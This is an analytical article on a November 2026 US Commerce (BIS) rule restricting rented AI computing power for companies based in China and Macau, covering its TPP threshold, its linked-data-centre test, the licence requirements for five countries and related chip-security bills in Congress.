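In the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS says exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from D:5 or Macau.

This largely closes a gap that BIS had created. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally ship a chip to Beijing could therefore keep the same chip in a data center in Johor and rent it to a Beijing customer.

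BIS did not simply declare renting to be an export. It attached the restriction to the chips and to what their holder does with them. The EAR already count a change in an item's use within a country as a transfer, and a transfer can require a licence. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and two years later starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator now needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. It also applies to chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value. (The EAR usually exempt foreign products that contain only a little controlled American content.)

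Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption is sensible as policy but hard to check, because a chip used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model. The data centre would have to trust its customer's description of the work or examine the work closely.

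### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s, or 200 GB300s at about 60,000 TPP each, before the requirement applies. Two full racks of 72 GB300s stay below the threshold at 8,640,000 TPP, but three exceed it at 12,960,000.

The two fleets have nearly the same TPP but are not equally useful for training, because the GB300's rating comes from 4-bit calculations. The table compares them at 8 bits, with the chips running at 40 per cent of peak. The last column uses the earlier estimate that training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

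| Chip | Most chips within the threshold | Combined peak at 8 bits (operations per second) | Time to repeat V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | About 64 days |
| GB300 | 200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | About 96 days |

A Chinese company could thus rent enough chips to train a model like V3 in two or three months without anyone needing a licence under this provision. But the leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of V3, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take the 757 H100s more than five years. A customer below the threshold can still train for as long as it pays the rent, because TPP measures speed rather than total work.

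It is less clear whose computing power counts towards the total. BIS refers to data centres that supply "companies" based in D:5 or Macau in its summary of the rule, but to supplying "an entity" in the background section. A data centre with ten Chinese clients that rent 100 H100s each would be over the threshold if BIS adds them together, but could rent 757 to each client if BIS counts them separately. Morrison Foerster's description suggests a combined total, and the firm recommends that companies comment on how the counting works.

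### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS therefore counts the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

Suppose a European cloud company rents 400 H100s in Paris and 450 in Frankfurt to the same Beijing customer:

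Paris: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Frankfurt: 450 × 15,832 = 7,124,400 TPP

Together: 13,457,200 TPP

Each site is well below 12,000,000, so the company needs no licence under this provision if it runs them as separate businesses with separate systems. It does need one if its software moves jobs between the two sites according to which has free chips, because that links them.

As Morrison Foerster describes it, the test does not depend on connection speed, so sites in Paris and Frankfurt count as one facility even if the link between them is thousands of times slower than NVLink. This matters because DiLoCo and similar training methods can work over slow links.

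The test works less well when the customer links the clusters itself. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, all below the threshold, and use DiLoCo to train one model on all 7,000. At 40 per cent of peak, they would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Even if splitting the run wasted a third of that, the total would still be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It's doubtful whether ten competitors that share only a customer are "linked" under the rule, and none of them could easily discover the other nine. The January 2025 exception for small orders had a similar weakness.

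Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. An operator might do this to simplify the count, but some will presumably break up a linked network to stay under the threshold. In that case, the rule would have discouraged a cluster without any anti-clustering software.

### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

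Under the second new requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

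The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The exclusion does not depend on the size of the order, so unless one of the EAR's license exceptions applies, a university in Kuala Lumpur that wants fifty chips would seem to need a licence too, and might have preferred the March draft.

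For most other small buyers, the rule matters mainly because it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, controls on model weights and country quotas. The law firm Perkins Coie had put the standard quota at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for these chips and restored older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam and the Gulf states. A German university can now buy fifty chips for its own research without a licence or an exemption.

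### The rule and the March draft compared

| | March 2026 draft, as reported | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence | Almost everywhere | Certain countries, and any data centre that provides more than the threshold to companies based in D:5 or Macau |
| What the size limit counts | Chips that a foreign buyer acquires | Computing power that such companies can use |
| Lowest limit | 1,000 chips, probably 60,000,000 TPP | 12,000,000 TPP |
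| Treatment of linking | The recipient's software prevents it | Linked sites count as one |
| Supervision after the sale | The exporter monitors the chips | Exporters and data centres investigate their customers, and a change of use can require a licence |

The draft would have restricted what all small buyers could build, including those that posed little threat, such as a French hospital with a cluster of 900 GPUs. Under the November rule, a buyer outside the restricted countries can link as many chips as it likes, and the law applies only when companies from D:5 countries or Macau use a lot of them. This better fits the risk BIS describes, which is Chinese access to computing power.

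BIS also no longer depends on a program that the recipient can delete. But an operator can break the November rule without defeating any technology, by hiding who its customer is or failing to check carefully. Shell companies are cheap, as CNAS pointed out, and a data centre operator in Frankfurt is probably worse than an intelligence agency at working out who ultimately owns a start-up in Dubai.

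The rule's summary lists licence requirements, due diligence and reports, but does not mention monitoring technology or anti-clustering software. The summary may leave out details of the 132-page rule, and BIS can in any case attach conditions to individual licences, as it did with supercomputers in the 1990s. A Malaysian cloud company that applies for a licence in 2027 may well have to accept location checks.

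Exporters also have a new reason to monitor chips voluntarily, because a seller that may be held responsible for what it should have known about a data centre will want some evidence of what happened there. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports on the chips and their location, but the rule depends mainly on who is renting them.

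### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised questions about the choice of countries, the government's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of complying with it.

The choice of countries is the easiest part to defend. The Megaspeed case explains why Singapore and Malaysia are on the list, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries if smugglers move. They probably will, since adding a country takes longer than setting up a shell company there. A law-abiding company that chose Thailand for a data centre years ago could still object that it now has to wait for licences that a competitor in Japan doesn't need.

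Enforcement is a more serious problem, because the rule gives BIS's few officers abroad more to check. Counting servers is fairly simple, but to enforce the new threshold an officer may have to study rental contracts, trace who owns the customers and work out whether two sites share workloads. Most of this evidence belongs to the data centre, which has an interest in what the officer concludes. The threat of losing future chip supplies may do more than inspections to encourage compliance, because a cloud company that cannot buy new chips soon becomes uncompetitive.

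Companies with no Chinese customers will bear part of the cost, because they have to investigate to confirm that they have none. Large cloud companies already screen their clients, but a small one that sells computing time through resellers may not know who its final users are, and the rule covers both direct and indirect access.

Morrison Foerster adds the legal objection that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were lawful. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have good reason to object if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations.

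BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies and that Commerce cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS could then change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres, but exporters must comply in the meantime.

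### Bills in Congress

While Commerce moved towards controls on customers, Congress kept working on monitoring the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026, the same month Commerce withdrew its draft. The bill's main provision would require Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

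The committee defines a mechanism broadly. Commerce could choose location signals or accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations, which are statements by the company rather than signed reports from the chip. The bill would therefore require something like the draft's monitoring condition for both large and small sales, but possibly without requiring new technology. The requirement concerns diversion and would not itself limit how buyers link their chips.

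Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is fair, as the Malaysian case that CNAS described illustrates. A visit deters smuggling only if inspectors might return without warning. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline much too long. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

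The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately responded to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision in late November to require some customers to use location software supports Foster's account, at least for recent chips.

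Another bill overlaps with the November rule and would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed it in 2025, and the House has passed it. The bill would give BIS a clearer legal basis for controlling rented computing power, which would help if a cloud company challenged the rule in court. Tang reports that senators have also proposed to let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

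The most likely route for these measures is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House approved its version on 22 July. By November senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Members of the committee wanted the measures in the final defence package, which negotiators expected to release that month.
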